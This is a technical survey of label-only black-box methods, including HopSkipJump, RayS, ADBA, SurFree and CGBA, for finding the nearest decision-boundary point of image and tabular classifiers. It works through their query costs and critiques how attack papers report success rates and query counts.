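Fawzi and colleagues used networks' weights to search random subspaces for the closest boundary point, testing 1,000 images on each of four networks. The average distance was within 10% of the predicted ρ√(n/m), even when the subspace's dimension m was only 1% of the image's dimension n. A subspace that small therefore contains a boundary point about ten times as far away as the closest one overall, but finding it takes a search within the subspace, and random draws are a poor way to search. Fawzi and colleagues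 also tried a structured subspace made from copies of three words in different sizes and positions. Its dimension was about 1/228 of the image's, and it still contained an imperceptible change that flipped the label. This was one example, and it doesn't show that smooth patterns do better than random ones. A searcher can test whether they do by comparing the median radius of smooth and unrestricted directions on a few inputs.

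Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, learn a smaller search space from data by training an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each record into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The search alters the compressed numbers, reconstructs a record and queries its label, while features such as age stay fixed. This favours altered records that resemble real ones. In their hypothetical example, a 22-year-old who was refused credit might reduce her card debt and save more, but quadrupling her income would be unrealistic. The method requires training data, and it minimises the distance between compressed records, so its result may be far from the closest input with a different label in the original norm.

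Searches under the L-infinity norm often use sign vectors, whose entries are all +1 or −1. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in this norm lies along the sign vector whose signs match those of u. This reduces the search to a finite list of directions, though the list has 2ⁿ entries. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a method by Chen and Gu that searches a discrete set of this kind. Random picks from the list are usually poor. If the entries of u are spread like Gaussian draws, the boundary distance along the best of 1,000 random sign vectors for a CIFAR-10 picture is still about 14 times the minimum. But if a single feature decides the label, half of all sign vectors give the exact L-infinity boundary distance.

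The searcher can also make the directions orthogonal (at right angles to each other) by subtracting from each new Gaussian vector its components along the earlier ones. The squared cosines between u and a full set of n orthogonal directions add up to 1, so at least one is 1/n or more. If the searcher tries each direction both forwards and backwards, the best radius for a flat boundary is therefore at most √n times the boundary distance. This guarantees a factor of 5.5 or better with 60 rays for 30 features, and 55 or better with 6,144 rays for CIFAR-10. The typical factor for CIFAR-10 is about 15, but 6,144 independent directions would do just as well, because random directions in so many dimensions are already almost orthogonal.

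Clipping pixels to the valid range changes the angles between directions. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 images of handwritten digits, using the procedures of two earlier studies that relied on sets of orthogonal directions. After clipping, no pair of directions was exactly orthogonal.

### One query per direction

The searcher needs only the shortest radius, so it can test each new direction once at the best radius so far, D, and bisect only if the label there is flipped. Cheng and colleagues point out that if the ray crosses the boundary only once, this query shows whether the direction's radius is larger or smaller than D. *ADBA* uses a similar shortcut.

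```
given: x0, directions in random order, tolerance t

i = label(x0)
search directions in full until one flips
D = upper end of its final bracket
for each remaining direction d:
    if label(x0 + (D - t)*d) != i:
        bisect between 0 and D - t
        D = upper end of the final bracket
return D and the flipped input found there
```

The searcher tests at D − t instead of D, so it bisects only when it can improve the result by at least the tolerance.

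To estimate the cost, suppose that the radii are independent draws from one distribution and that each ray crosses once. The k-th direction then has the shortest radius so far with probability 1/k. Over 1,000 directions, the expected number of new shortest radii is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. If the first radius is 1.703, as in the worked example, growing steps and bisection find it in 20 queries. The other 999 directions take one query each. About 6.5 of them flip, and each of these takes at most 11 more queries to bisect. The total is

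20 + 999 + 6.5 × 11 ≈ 1,090 queries,

compared with 20,000 for measuring every direction in full at the same price. If the searcher shuffles a fixed list of directions, the radii don't even need to be independent, because each direction is equally likely to come last among those tried so far. The estimate fails for methods that use earlier answers to improve the direction, such as those that Liu and colleagues review, since each new direction is then more likely to beat the old ones.

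Sharing saves many queries, but using the saved queries to test more random directions helps little. With 20,000 queries, the searcher could test almost 20,000 directions, which would reduce the factor for a CIFAR-10 picture from 17 to about 14.

Testing at a single distance can also miss a good direction when the ray crosses the boundary more than once. In the earlier example, the label along one ray is flipped from 0.70 to 0.90 and again beyond 1.703. If D is 1.2, the test returns the starting label and the searcher discards a direction whose radius is 0.70. If D is 2, the test returns a flipped label, but bisection then finds the crossing at 1.703 and misses the one at 0.70. In both cases D is still a valid upper bound on the boundary distance, but it could have been tighter.

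More tests per direction reduce this risk. Tests at D, D/1.25 and D/1.25² hit any flipped stretch that starts before D, ends beyond 0.64D, and has a far end at least 25% further out than its near end. For 1,000 directions, this raises the total to about 3,100 queries. A finer search along a few dozen rejected directions shows whether the extra tests are worthwhile.

Several starting inputs can share queries too. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) estimate boundary distances at many artificial inputs to train a replacement for an older model. Their more precise algorithm stores one set of random points in a ball and reuses it around each starting input. It then moves the centre to the closest point with a different label, shrinks the ball and repeats. With 10,000 starting inputs, 1,000 points per ball and five rounds, this takes about 50 million queries.

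Jiménez and Pujol also give an algorithm that needs fewer queries. It places the starting inputs in small clusters and surrounds each cluster with one cloud of labelled points. It then estimates each input's distance to the boundary as the distance to the closest point in the cloud with a different label. With 100 clusters of 100 inputs and 1,000 points per cloud, the total falls to 110,000 queries. This works because they can choose where to put the starting inputs. An auditor who has to test particular people's records may not find them clustered this way. The distance to a sampled point also overstates the distance to the boundary, and more so in high dimensions. Jiménez and Pujol's tests used data with 2 to 60 features.

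### Growing Spheres

A search can also organise its queries by distance and leave the directions to chance. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, developed the Growing Spheres algorithm to explain single decisions when the searcher has neither the model nor any other data. It assumes that all features have the same range and works as follows:

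1. Draw N random points in a ball of radius η around x₀ and query them all.
2. If any point is flipped, halve η and repeat step 1. Continue until no point is flipped.
3. Sample N points from each successive shell outside the ball until one is flipped.
4. Take the flipped point closest to x₀.
5. Reset the feature that has changed least to its original value and query the result. Repeat while the label stays flipped, then return the last flipped point.

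Step 2 halves the radius each time, while step 3 extends it by adding shells of thickness η. The printed pseudocode also skips a shell. It sets the first shell between η and 2η but moves outwards before drawing any points, so sampling starts between 2η and 3η. This matters most when step 2 has halved η at least once, because the ball of radius 2η then contained flipped points and the sample from the ball of radius η did not, so the skipped shell is likely to contain some. Setting the outer limit to η before the loop fixes this.

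Finding no flipped inputs in a sample from the initial ball doesn't prove that the ball contains none, and the algorithm never samples inside it again. Laugel and colleagues draw each point's distance from the centre evenly between the shell's two limits and describe the result as uniform over the shell, but uniform sampling would favour the outer part, which has more volume. Their version is preferable in the initial ball because, with 58 features, truly uniform sampling would put practically every point in the outer half of the radius.

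The additive growth makes the algorithm use many queries. Laugel and colleagues used N = 10,000 and η = 0.001. Suppose the input has 58 features, like the news articles in their experiment, and a flat boundary lies 0.5 away. The first 5 million queries all return the starting label, because they test points within 0.5 of x₀. Beyond that, only a tiny part of each shell is flipped, so the first flipped point typically appears at about 0.9, after almost 9 million queries. Testing random directions at the best radius so far would typically reach the same distance with around 340,000 queries. Shells that grow by a constant factor would also save many queries, and bisecting between x₀ and the flipped point would recover the precision lost by making the shells thicker.

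Step 5 is useful with any search method because it simplifies the explanation and reduces the L2 distance. Laugel and colleagues applied the algorithm to a model that predicts whether a news article will get more than 1,400 shares. For all 11,893 test articles, the final point differed from the original article in at most 17 of the 58 features, and for 80% of them it differed in nine or fewer.

### Measuring many directions around one input

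He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tried to recognise images that someone had altered to change the label. They wanted the whole range of distances from an image to the boundary, so they could not reject directions after one query. For each CIFAR-10 image, they searched along 1,000 random orthogonal directions. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, they used a full set of 784 directions and searched both ways along each, making 1,568 rays. They took fixed steps along each ray until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. This took up to about 70 seconds per image on one graphics card. A second network, trained on these distances and labels, distinguished altered digits from unaltered ones with 90.4% accuracy.

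The same data are much less informative about the boundary distance. Each CIFAR-10 step was a root mean square change of 2 units per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, which is an L2 distance of 0.43 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Using the weights of their normally trained network, He and colleagues found images with a changed label at an average distance of only 0.82 units, less than half a step. Their label-only search was too coarse to measure such a distance, even if one of its 1,000 rays had pointed in the right direction.

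Paiton and colleagues used the weights to choose better directions. For each CIFAR-10 image, they looked for the closest flipped input, then for the closest one in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on until they had 50 axes. They then drew 100 random directions inside subspaces spanned by these axes and bisected along each. In the normally trained network, 98% of the images had a flipped input within an L2 distance of 0.25 along the first axis, and 89% had one along the tenth. The radii in directions between the axes grew smoothly and slowly as the subspace gained dimensions. For one image, random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace had a mean radius of 0.093, and repeating the draw ten times changed this mean by less than 1%.

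These averages leave out directions whose boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. For the normally trained network, at least 40% of the sampled directions stayed within the range. For handwritten digits, about 90% of the boundary points in a six-dimensional subspace fell outside that range.

The 50 axes also show where the flat-boundary calculation fails. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first axis would point straight at it, and every direction orthogonal to that axis would run parallel to the boundary. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so flat boundaries with the nine other labels could account for at most nine axes. Since Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, the boundaries must bend or consist of many pieces. They measured stronger curvature inside these subspaces than inside random ones. This is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that the boundary is nearly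 flat in planes containing the closest boundary point and a random direction. The boundary can look flat along most directions and still bend towards the input along a few dozen others, which random sampling in 3,072 dimensions is very unlikely to find.

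## Using earlier answers to improve the direction

Earlier answers contain information about where the boundary lies. A search that draws every direction afresh uses them only to keep track of the shortest radius so far, but several published methods also use them to choose the next direction. These methods treat the radius as a function r(d) of the direction d and try to minimize it.

The function is awkward to minimise because it has no value for rays along which the label never flips, it can jump where a ray only just touches a flipped region, and the searcher can't observe its slope. The searcher can still compare a new direction with the best one so far by using the one-query test at the best radius found.

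These methods were published as attacks because they are designed to find a flipped input within a permitted distance of x₀. If they don't stop once they find one, the same procedures estimate the distance to the boundary. Each uses its query budget to look for closer flipped inputs, and the distance to the closest one found is an upper bound on the boundary distance.

### Flipping blocks of signs

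RayS, by Chen and Gu, uses the L-infinity norm and searches only sign vectors. A flat boundary shows why this can work. Each number in the input then has a fixed weight wⱼ, and the label changes when the weighted sum of the changes reaches some margin m. Along a sign vector d, this happens at

r(d) = m / (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ),

provided that the sum in brackets is positive. Reversing the sign dⱼ changes that sum by −2wⱼdⱼ, whatever the other signs are. The searcher can therefore settle the signs one at a time, or in groups.

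Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Start with all signs positive and bisect to find the radius.
2. Divide the list of numbers into two equal blocks. Reverse all the signs in one block and keep the change if it shortens the radius. Then do the same with the other block.
3. Halve the blocks and repeat, until each block is a single number or the query budget runs out.

Suppose an input has four numbers and its label changes when 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 2δ₄ reaches 1.

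| Signs tried | Weighted sum | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 2 | 0.50 | start |
| − − + + | −6 | none | rejected |
| + + − − | 6 | 0.17 | kept |
| − + − − | 0 | none | rejected |
| + − − − | 4 | 0.25 | rejected |
| + + + − | −2 | none | rejected |
| + + − + | 10 | 0.10 | kept |

The last direction matches the sign of every weight, so no sign vector has a shorter radius. The example also shows the weakness of working in blocks. Reversing the last two signs together raised the sum by only 4, because changing δ₃ added 8 and changing δ₄ subtracted 4. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. If the last weight had been 4 instead of 2, reversing the block would not have changed the sum.

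Splitting the blocks down to single numbers takes 7,166 sign reversals for a CIFAR-10 picture and over 400,000 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. On large images, the budget usually runs out while the blocks are still big. So besides assuming that the boundary is close to flat, RayS assumes that neighbouring numbers in the list mostly need the same sign.

Testing a reversal at the best radius so far takes one query. If the reversal helps, bisection takes about ten more, going by the average that *ADBA* reports for RayS at an accuracy of 0.001. A long run of rejected reversals can mean either that the search is failing or that it has reached a minimum, so a searcher who sees one with large blocks should try smaller blocks, or group the numbers differently, before stopping.

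### Comparing two directions at one radius

ADBA keeps the blocks but doesn't measure the radius of each new direction. It takes two neighbouring blocks, reverses one to make direction d₁ and the other to make d₂, and queries both at the current best radius. If neither changes the label, the old direction stays. If exactly one does, it becomes the new best direction. If both do, ADBA lowers the radius and then adjusts it by bisection, querying both directions each time, until only one changes the label. If the search interval becomes narrower than 0.002 before that happens, ADBA takes d₁.

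Suppose that the two radii are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the trial radius is the median of that distribution. The probability that exactly one direction flips is then ½. Otherwise, both radii lie on the same side of the trial radius, and the searcher repeats the test at the median of that side. This takes two trials on average, or four queries. On six image networks, the measured average was between 3.4 and 4.8 queries per round. This isn't a direct test of the calculation, because the average includes rounds that ended after two queries when neither direction beat the old one.

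The independence assumption is doubtful, since d₁ and d₂ share all their signs outside two blocks. *ADBA* also reports a statistical test of whether the two radii have the same distribution and interprets a p-value below 0.000001 as confirmation, but a p-value that small is strong evidence that the distributions differ. The method works without the assumption, which is needed only for the estimate of four queries.

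A variant called ADBA-md replaces the midpoint with the median of a curve fitted to radii from 100 images. Most new radii lie only a little below the current best, so the median is at about 0.73 of the best radius instead of 0.5. For implementing either version, the paper's prose is a better guide than its pseudocode, which calculates the new midpoint before it moves the end of the interval. As a result, after a trial radius that is too small, the pseudocode can move to an even smaller one.

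ADBA saves queries by giving up some information. If both reversals would have helped, it keeps one and doesn't retry the other at that block size. The radius it stores is only an upper bound on the radius of the stored direction, so a new direction can replace a better one. Also comparing the winner with the old direction would prevent this, but in the paper's tests it raised the average number of queries by 7% to 18%. For a distance estimate, it is worth bisecting along the final direction, which takes about ten queries and can only tighten the result.

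DPAttack, a 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, belongs to the same family and changes both the starting signs and the blocks. To choose the signs, it divides the image into small squares, separates each square into coarse and fine patterns, and calculates how much each pattern varies across the image. It then draws random noise with the same mix of patterns and takes the sign of each number in the noise. None of these steps queries the classifier. DPAttack also has a second set of signs, made from coloured squares. A procedure called BiLiSearch, which combines bisection with a line search, chooses the set with the shorter radius.

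From there, DPAttack reverses whole runs of equal signs, which RayS and ADBA would split. A photograph with about 150,000 numbers has 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the size of the squares. Reversing whole runs reduces the number of possible reversals and limits gain cancellation if the starting signs already follow the true ones.

Whether they do depends on the network. Liu and colleagues prove that the starting signs agree with the true ones more often than chance, assuming that the network responds most to the patterns that vary most in the image. They report a strong correlation between response and variation for standard networks, but their figures vary. For the brightness of the image, the correlation was 0.81 for one network and 0.70 for another, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For the image's two colour channels, ResNet-50's correlation was above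 0.9.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Direct search tests one change to the direction at a time. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) instead queries a batch of points around a single boundary point and combines their labels into one new direction. This direction estimates the boundary's normal at that point, which is at right angles to the boundary and points into the flipped region.

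Let y be a boundary point, and let v₁, …, v_B be random directions of length 1. The searcher queries y + δv_b for each of them, with a small probe length δ, and records φ_b = +1 if the label is flipped and −1 if it isn't. The estimate is

w = (φ₁v₁ + … + φ_B v_B) / B.

Probes that land in the flipped region tend to point along the normal. The others tend to point in the opposite direction, so they are multiplied by −1 to reverse them. Averaging all the probes then keeps the component along the normal, while the other components largely cancel.

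For a flat boundary, we can calculate how good the estimate is. Each labelled probe contributes √(2/(πn)) along the normal on average. The components at right angles to it behave like a random walk, and after averaging they leave a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between w and the true normal is therefore about

1 / √(1 + πn/(2B)).

For a CIFAR-10 picture, averaging 1,000 probes gives a cosine of 0.41, while the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of 0.058. Averaging does better because every probe contributes, including those whose own direction is poor.

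Each iteration k of HopSkipJump has four steps:

1. Bisect between x₀ and the current flipped input, and take the flipped end of the bracket as y. Let D be its distance from x₀.
2. Send 100√k probes around y, calculate w and scale it to length 1.
3. Query y + ξw, starting with ξ = D/√k, and halve ξ until the label is flipped.
4. Use that point as the flipped input in the next iteration.

Step 3 moves further into the flipped region. The line from the new point back to x₀ then crosses the boundary at a different place, usually closer to x₀ than the previous crossing. If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, a step of length D halves the angle between the search direction and the normal.

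The step sizes in step 3 form a geometric series, as in the search along one ray, but they shrink instead of growing because HopSkipJump starts from a flipped input and looks for the largest planned step that stays in the flipped region.

For example, if the boundary is flat and we ignore pixel limits, a typical random ray for a CIFAR-10 picture has a radius 82 times the boundary distance. One iteration with the estimated normals reduces this factor to about 9, and five reduce it to 2.8. The five iterations use about 840 probes, 108 queries for bisection and 5 for the steps, or roughly 950 queries in total. Trying random directions with a similar number of queries leaves a factor of 17. The probes within an iteration don't depend on each other, so the searcher can send them as a batch.

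### What the normal estimate depends on

The boundary has to be smooth and nearly flat over the length of the probes. Chen and colleagues show that the cosine between the expected value of w and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²n² / (8G²),

where G is the size of the gradient of the score margin at y, and L limits how quickly that gradient changes between nearby points. To keep this error small as n grows, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, and they set it to the distance of the current flipped input from x₀ divided by n. The bound concerns the average over infinitely many probes. The noise from a limited number comes on top of it.

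Such short probes require y to be very close to the boundary. A typical probe moves only δ/√n along the normal, so if y is much further away than that, almost all the probes return the same label. HopSkipJump therefore bisects until the bracket is narrower than 1/n^1.5 of its original length, which takes 18 queries for CIFAR-10. Since y is still slightly inside the flipped region, more than half of the probes tend to return the flipped label. Chen and colleagues subtract the average label from each φ_b before averaging, which reduces the noise when the two labels are unevenly represented.

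If the share of flipped probes is close to 0% or 100%, w contains almost no information, and the searcher should bisect further or lengthen the probes. If a step has to be halved many times, the estimated normal is wrong or the flipped region is narrow.

The published settings don't work with 8-bit images. At a distance of 1 from x₀, a CIFAR-10 probe has length 1/3,072, so it changes each pixel value by at most 0.0003, which is far too small a change to remain after rounding. If y is already an 8-bit image, every probe rounds back to y and returns the same label. Probes that change most pixels by a full level have an L2 length of around 0.2, which is about the boundary distance Paiton and colleagues measured for their normally trained CIFAR-10 network. For these longer probes to work, the boundary would have to be nearly flat over a much larger area.

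HopSkipJump also has a convergence proof, but it covers an idealised version with the exact gradient and two labels. The proof requires step sizes of D/k^q with q strictly between ½ and 1, while the published algorithm uses q = ½. Even when these conditions hold, the proof shows only that the search approaches a point where the line from x₀ meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property if the boundary is smooth there, but many more distant points may have it too.

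A related method, Sign-OPT, estimates the slope of r(d) itself. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the searcher turns the current direction slightly towards each of about 200 random directions and uses the one-query test at the old radius to find out whether the radius gets longer or shorter. Adding up the random directions, with a plus sign for longer and a minus sign for shorter, estimates the direction in which the radius grows fastest. The calculation is almost the same as HopSkipJump's, except that all the probes lie at the same distance from x₀.

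### Searching along an arc

HopSkipJump still has to choose a step length along the estimated normal. Geometric methods avoid this by searching along a curve that starts at y and ends at x₀.

Let d be the direction from x₀ to y, and let v be any direction at right angles to d. Together they define a plane through x₀. In that plane, draw the circle that has the line from x₀ to y as its diameter, and take the half on the side of v. Its points are

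x₀ + D cos ψ · (d cos ψ + v sin ψ),

where the angle ψ runs from 0 at y to 90° at x₀. The distance from x₀ is D cos ψ, so every point after y is closer than y.

The arc must meet the boundary because its ends, x₀ and y, have different labels, so the label has to change somewhere along any unbroken path between them. The searcher can find such a change by bisecting the angle ψ. This argument doesn't require the boundary to be flat or even smooth. A straight ray from x₀ in a newly estimated direction, by contrast, may never meet the boundary.

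However, the change may lie right next to y, and then the search gains nothing. The arc leaves y in the direction v. If the boundary is smooth and v points partly along the normal at y, the arc first enters the flipped region and must leave it at a point closer to x₀. If v points the other way, the arc may leave the flipped region immediately. The arc, like a ray, can also cross the boundary more than once.

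If the boundary is flat, the crossing is the closest boundary point in the whole plane. The boundary then appears as a straight line through y, and any point on the circle sees the diameter at a right angle, so the line from x₀ to the crossing is perpendicular to the boundary. Let u be the boundary's normal and ρ the boundary distance. The new distance is

ρ / √((u·d)² + (u·v)²),

where u·d and u·v are the cosines of the angles between u and the two directions. Progress depends entirely on how closely v is aligned with the normal.

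### A random plane or an estimated one

In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer choose v at random, perpendicular to d and to up to 100 recent choices of v. They object that HopSkipJump doesn't reduce the distance while it estimates a normal, so they use no queries to estimate one. Each iteration tests arc points at 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10° to find which side of d the flipped region is on, and stops at the first flipped point. It then bisects the angle in at most ten steps, so an iteration takes up to 16 queries.

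If the boundary is flat, trying all n − 1 directions perpendicular to the first would reach the exact minimum. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this would take up to 49,000 queries, and most directions would contribute little because the square of u·v averages at most 1/n for a random v. A typical plane shortens the distance by about 1.6% at 10 times the boundary distance, and by only about 0.05% at twice the boundary distance.

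If none of the six test points is flipped, SurFree drops the direction and reduces its largest test angle by 2%. After 100 failures in a row, that angle falls from 30° to 4°. A long run of dropped directions can mean that y is close to a minimum, or that the boundary bends so that no point at the tested angles is flipped. For boundaries with a slight bend, Maho and colleagues offer an option that measures a third boundary point halfway along the angle, fits a curve through the three points and tests the curve's lowest point. This option needs two more bisections per iteration and slowed the search in their tests on handwritten digits.

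To find better planes, SurFree draws v from patterns in the lower half of the image's frequencies and strengthens them where the image has strong patterns. Like the starting signs in DPAttack, this choice relies on a guess about what the network responds to.

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, return to estimating the normal and use the arc only to decide how far to move. An iteration works as follows:

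1. Send 30√k probes around y and average them into w, as HopSkipJump does.
2. Take the plane that contains w and the line from x₀ to y.
3. Test the arc on the side of w at 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, until a point is unflipped.
4. Bisect the arc between that point and y until the two ends are within 0.0001 of each other.

For a distance of 10 and an unflipped point at 45°, the last step takes 17 queries. After the first few iterations, most of the queries are probes.

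On a flat boundary, averaging uses queries more efficiently than searching random planes does. If B is small compared with n, a normal estimated from B probes raises the sum under the square root by about 2B/(πn), or 0.64/n per query. SurFree raises it by about 1/n using up to 16 queries. Yet Maho and colleagues found that SurFree did better than HopSkipJump on photographs, probably partly because SurFree used lower-frequency patterns while HopSkipJump worked on individual pixels. It may also have helped that SurFree tests points much further away, since short probes measure only which way the boundary faces at y, which is a poor guide to its position elsewhere if it bends.

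The arc itself adds little when the boundary is flat. In the example that starts at 82 times the boundary distance, with the same number of probes, five arc searches reach a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.8 for HopSkipJump. It helps more on curved boundaries. Reza and colleagues consider a parabola that curves away from x₀, whose closest point is at distance 1, and a boundary point y at distance 2.83 where the line from x₀ only grazes the curve. A straight search from x₀ along the exact normal at y reaches the boundary at 2.83 again, on the opposite side, so repeating it makes no progress. The arc reaches it at 1.12. (The last term of their printed equation for this case should be negative, but the solution they give is correct.)

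When Reza and colleagues searched for one particular label instead of any label other than the original, they observed that the arc works less well if the flipped region is narrow. Their variant CGBA-H starts halfway between y's direction and the estimated normal, and halves the angle until the arc point is flipped. It then bisects along the straight line from that point to x₀. When either version fails, the crossings stay next to y from one iteration to the next. More probes help if the estimate of the normal was poor, but not if y is a local minimum.

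The starting point matters too. When searching for a particular label, Reza and colleagues take up to 50 inputs with that label and choose the best direction among them using the one-query test at the best radius. On photographs, this took around 110 more queries than choosing a single input at random and reduced the starting distance from about 85 to below 55.

### The same arc in a compressed space

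Estimating a normal takes many probes because n is large. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reduce the dimension by moving CGBA's arc search into the compressed space of an autoencoder. Let z₀ be the compressed version of x₀, and let G be the decoder, the network that turns compressed lists back into images. The probes and the arc are made of lists z, and for each one the classifier receives the image

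x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀).

Adding only the difference between the two decoded images keeps the decoder's reconstruction error out of the measured distance. The decoder doesn't reproduce x₀ perfectly, so G(z₀) is already some distance from x₀ and may even have a different label. With the formula above, z = z₀ gives exactly x₀, and the search starts at distance zero. The argument that the arc must meet the boundary still holds, because the decoded image changes continuously as z moves along the arc.

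As in the autoencoder search for tabular data, though, the method minimises the distance between compressed lists, not between images. To get a boundary distance, a searcher should calculate ‖G(z) − G(z₀)‖ for every flipped query, after any clipping, and keep the smallest. This is an upper bound, because the decoder may not be able to produce the closest flipped image.

Khine and colleagues argue that using differences between decoded images raises the number of dimensions available to the search from k to 2k for lists of k numbers. Their theorem shows only that the set of all such differences, including those in which both images vary, has at most 2k dimensions. But in a search around one input, G(z₀) is fixed, so the images the search can reach still form a set of at most k dimensions.

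## Comparing methods by queries, distance and success

For a flat boundary, we can calculate which method needs fewer queries. Real boundaries are curved, and on photographs SurFree's random planes did better than HopSkipJump's averaged probes, although the calculation favors HopSkipJump. Choosing a method therefore requires tests on real networks, and which method does best often depends on what the testers chose to measure.

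### Three measures

Suppose a searcher runs one method on N starting inputs. Let Dᵢ(q) be the distance from input i to the closest flipped input found in the first q label queries, and let it be infinite until a flipped input turns up. Dᵢ(q) never rises as q grows, because the searcher keeps the best result. Most published comparisons use one of these measures:

- The median distance at budget Q is the median of Dᵢ(Q) over all N inputs.
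- The success share at budget Q and distance limit ε is the share of inputs with Dᵢ(Q) ≤ ε. Papers on attacks call it the attack success rate.
- The queries to first success for input i are the smallest q at which Dᵢ(q) ≤ ε.

For an odd number of inputs, the median distance is the smallest limit at which the success share exceeds one half. The median is a better measure of boundary distance, because the success share depends only on whether each distance is within a chosen limit.

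The invented results below compare two methods, A and B, on five inputs. The last column for each method shows how many queries it took to get within a distance of 0.5, and a dash means it had not done so after 2,000 queries.

| Input | A: distance at 200 queries | A: distance at 2,000 | A: queries to reach 0.5 | B: distance at 200 queries | B: distance at 2,000 | B: queries to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
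| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 340 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 1.1 | 0.4 | 900 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | – | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | – | 1.7 | 0.9 | – |

With 200 queries and a distance limit of 0.5, A succeeds on one input and B on none. With 2,000 queries and the same limit, B succeeds on four inputs and A on two. With 200 queries and a limit of 1.5, B succeeds on four and A on three. The method with the smaller median distance also changes with the number of queries, from A at 200 (0.9 against 1.1) to B at 2,000 (0.4 against 0.8).

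### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers average the queries to first success over the successful inputs only, which can make a method look faster when it fails on hard inputs. In the example, that average is 200 for A and 800 for B, but A's average includes only the two easiest inputs. If B had failed on inputs 3 and 4, its average would have halved to 400.

One remedy is to count each failure as the full budget. This gives 1,280 queries for A and 1,040 for B. A reader can often work out the same figure from a published table. If s is the success share, m the mean over successes and Q the budget, the mean with failures counted in full is

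s·m + (1 − s)·Q.

Another remedy is to take the median number of queries over all inputs, ranking failures last. This median is 900 for B and more than 2,000 for A. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) averages queries over all starting inputs, which is better than averaging over successes alone, as long as the reader also knows how many queries were counted for each failure.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of successes against the number of queries and reports the area under this curve divided by the query budget, Q. This normalized area equals 1 − m/Q, where m is the mean number of queries when each failure counts as Q queries. For its own method, the paper reports 81.0% success within 5,000 queries and a mean of 1,628 queries over successes. Including failures raises the mean to 2,269 queries, which gives an area of 0.546 and matches the published value.

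### Photographs under the L-infinity norm

*ADBA* compares six label-only methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The tests used 1,000 correctly classified images for each of six networks, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. OPT is the 2018 method of Cheng and colleagues, which Sign-OPT later refined. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, and its last column is calculated with the formula above.

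| Method | Success share | Mean queries, successes only | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 | 9,273 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 | 8,435 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 | 8,885 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 | 1,349 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 | 877 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 | 732 |

HopSkipJump and RayS are equally fast by mean queries over successes, but HopSkipJump needs more than six times as many queries as RayS when failures are included. Sign-OPT looks much slower than HopSkipJump when only successes are counted, but it succeeded on nearly twice as many images.

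RayS and both versions of ADBA had success rates of at least 98.8% on all six networks, and ADBA's mean query count over successful attacks was between 50% and 69% of RayS's. The comparison on DenseNet-161 is less certain than the others because RayS's mean and median there match HopSkipJump's on another network to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

Liu and colleagues later tested several of the same methods on ImageNet and ResNet-50 with the same limit of 0.05. They used 200 images and 13 budgets, four of which appear below. Bounce and TtBA also estimate the boundary's normal. The results for Bounce use what Liu and colleagues call its targeted start, and those for DPAttack use the version that picks a block size separately for each image.

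| Method | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Median queries over successes, budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 150 |
| Bounce | 17.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 8 |
| TtBA | 0.0% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 404 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% | 226 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 97 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 36 |

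The real methods also change rank as the query budget grows, as the invented ones did. TtBA is last at 200 queries, but at 5,000 it succeeds three times as often as Bounce. Bounce has by far the lowest median query count because it either succeeds almost immediately or, for most images, doesn't succeed at all.

The mean query count over successes also changes with the budget for a single method. ADBA's mean is 32 queries at a budget of 50 and 249 at a budget of 5,000, because the larger budget lets it succeed on harder images, which are then included in the mean.

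With 200 images, a success share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so DPAttack's 4-point lead over ADBA at 200 queries could be chance, but its 32.5-point lead at 50 queries could not. HopSkipJump's share falls from 20.0% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, which is another sign of noise. A searcher can instead run a method once per image, record the whole curve Dᵢ(q), and read off the result at each budget. This saves queries and removes this noise, because the share then can't fall as the budget grows. Running both methods on the same inputs also helps, because the searcher can then count the inputs on which only one of them succeeded.

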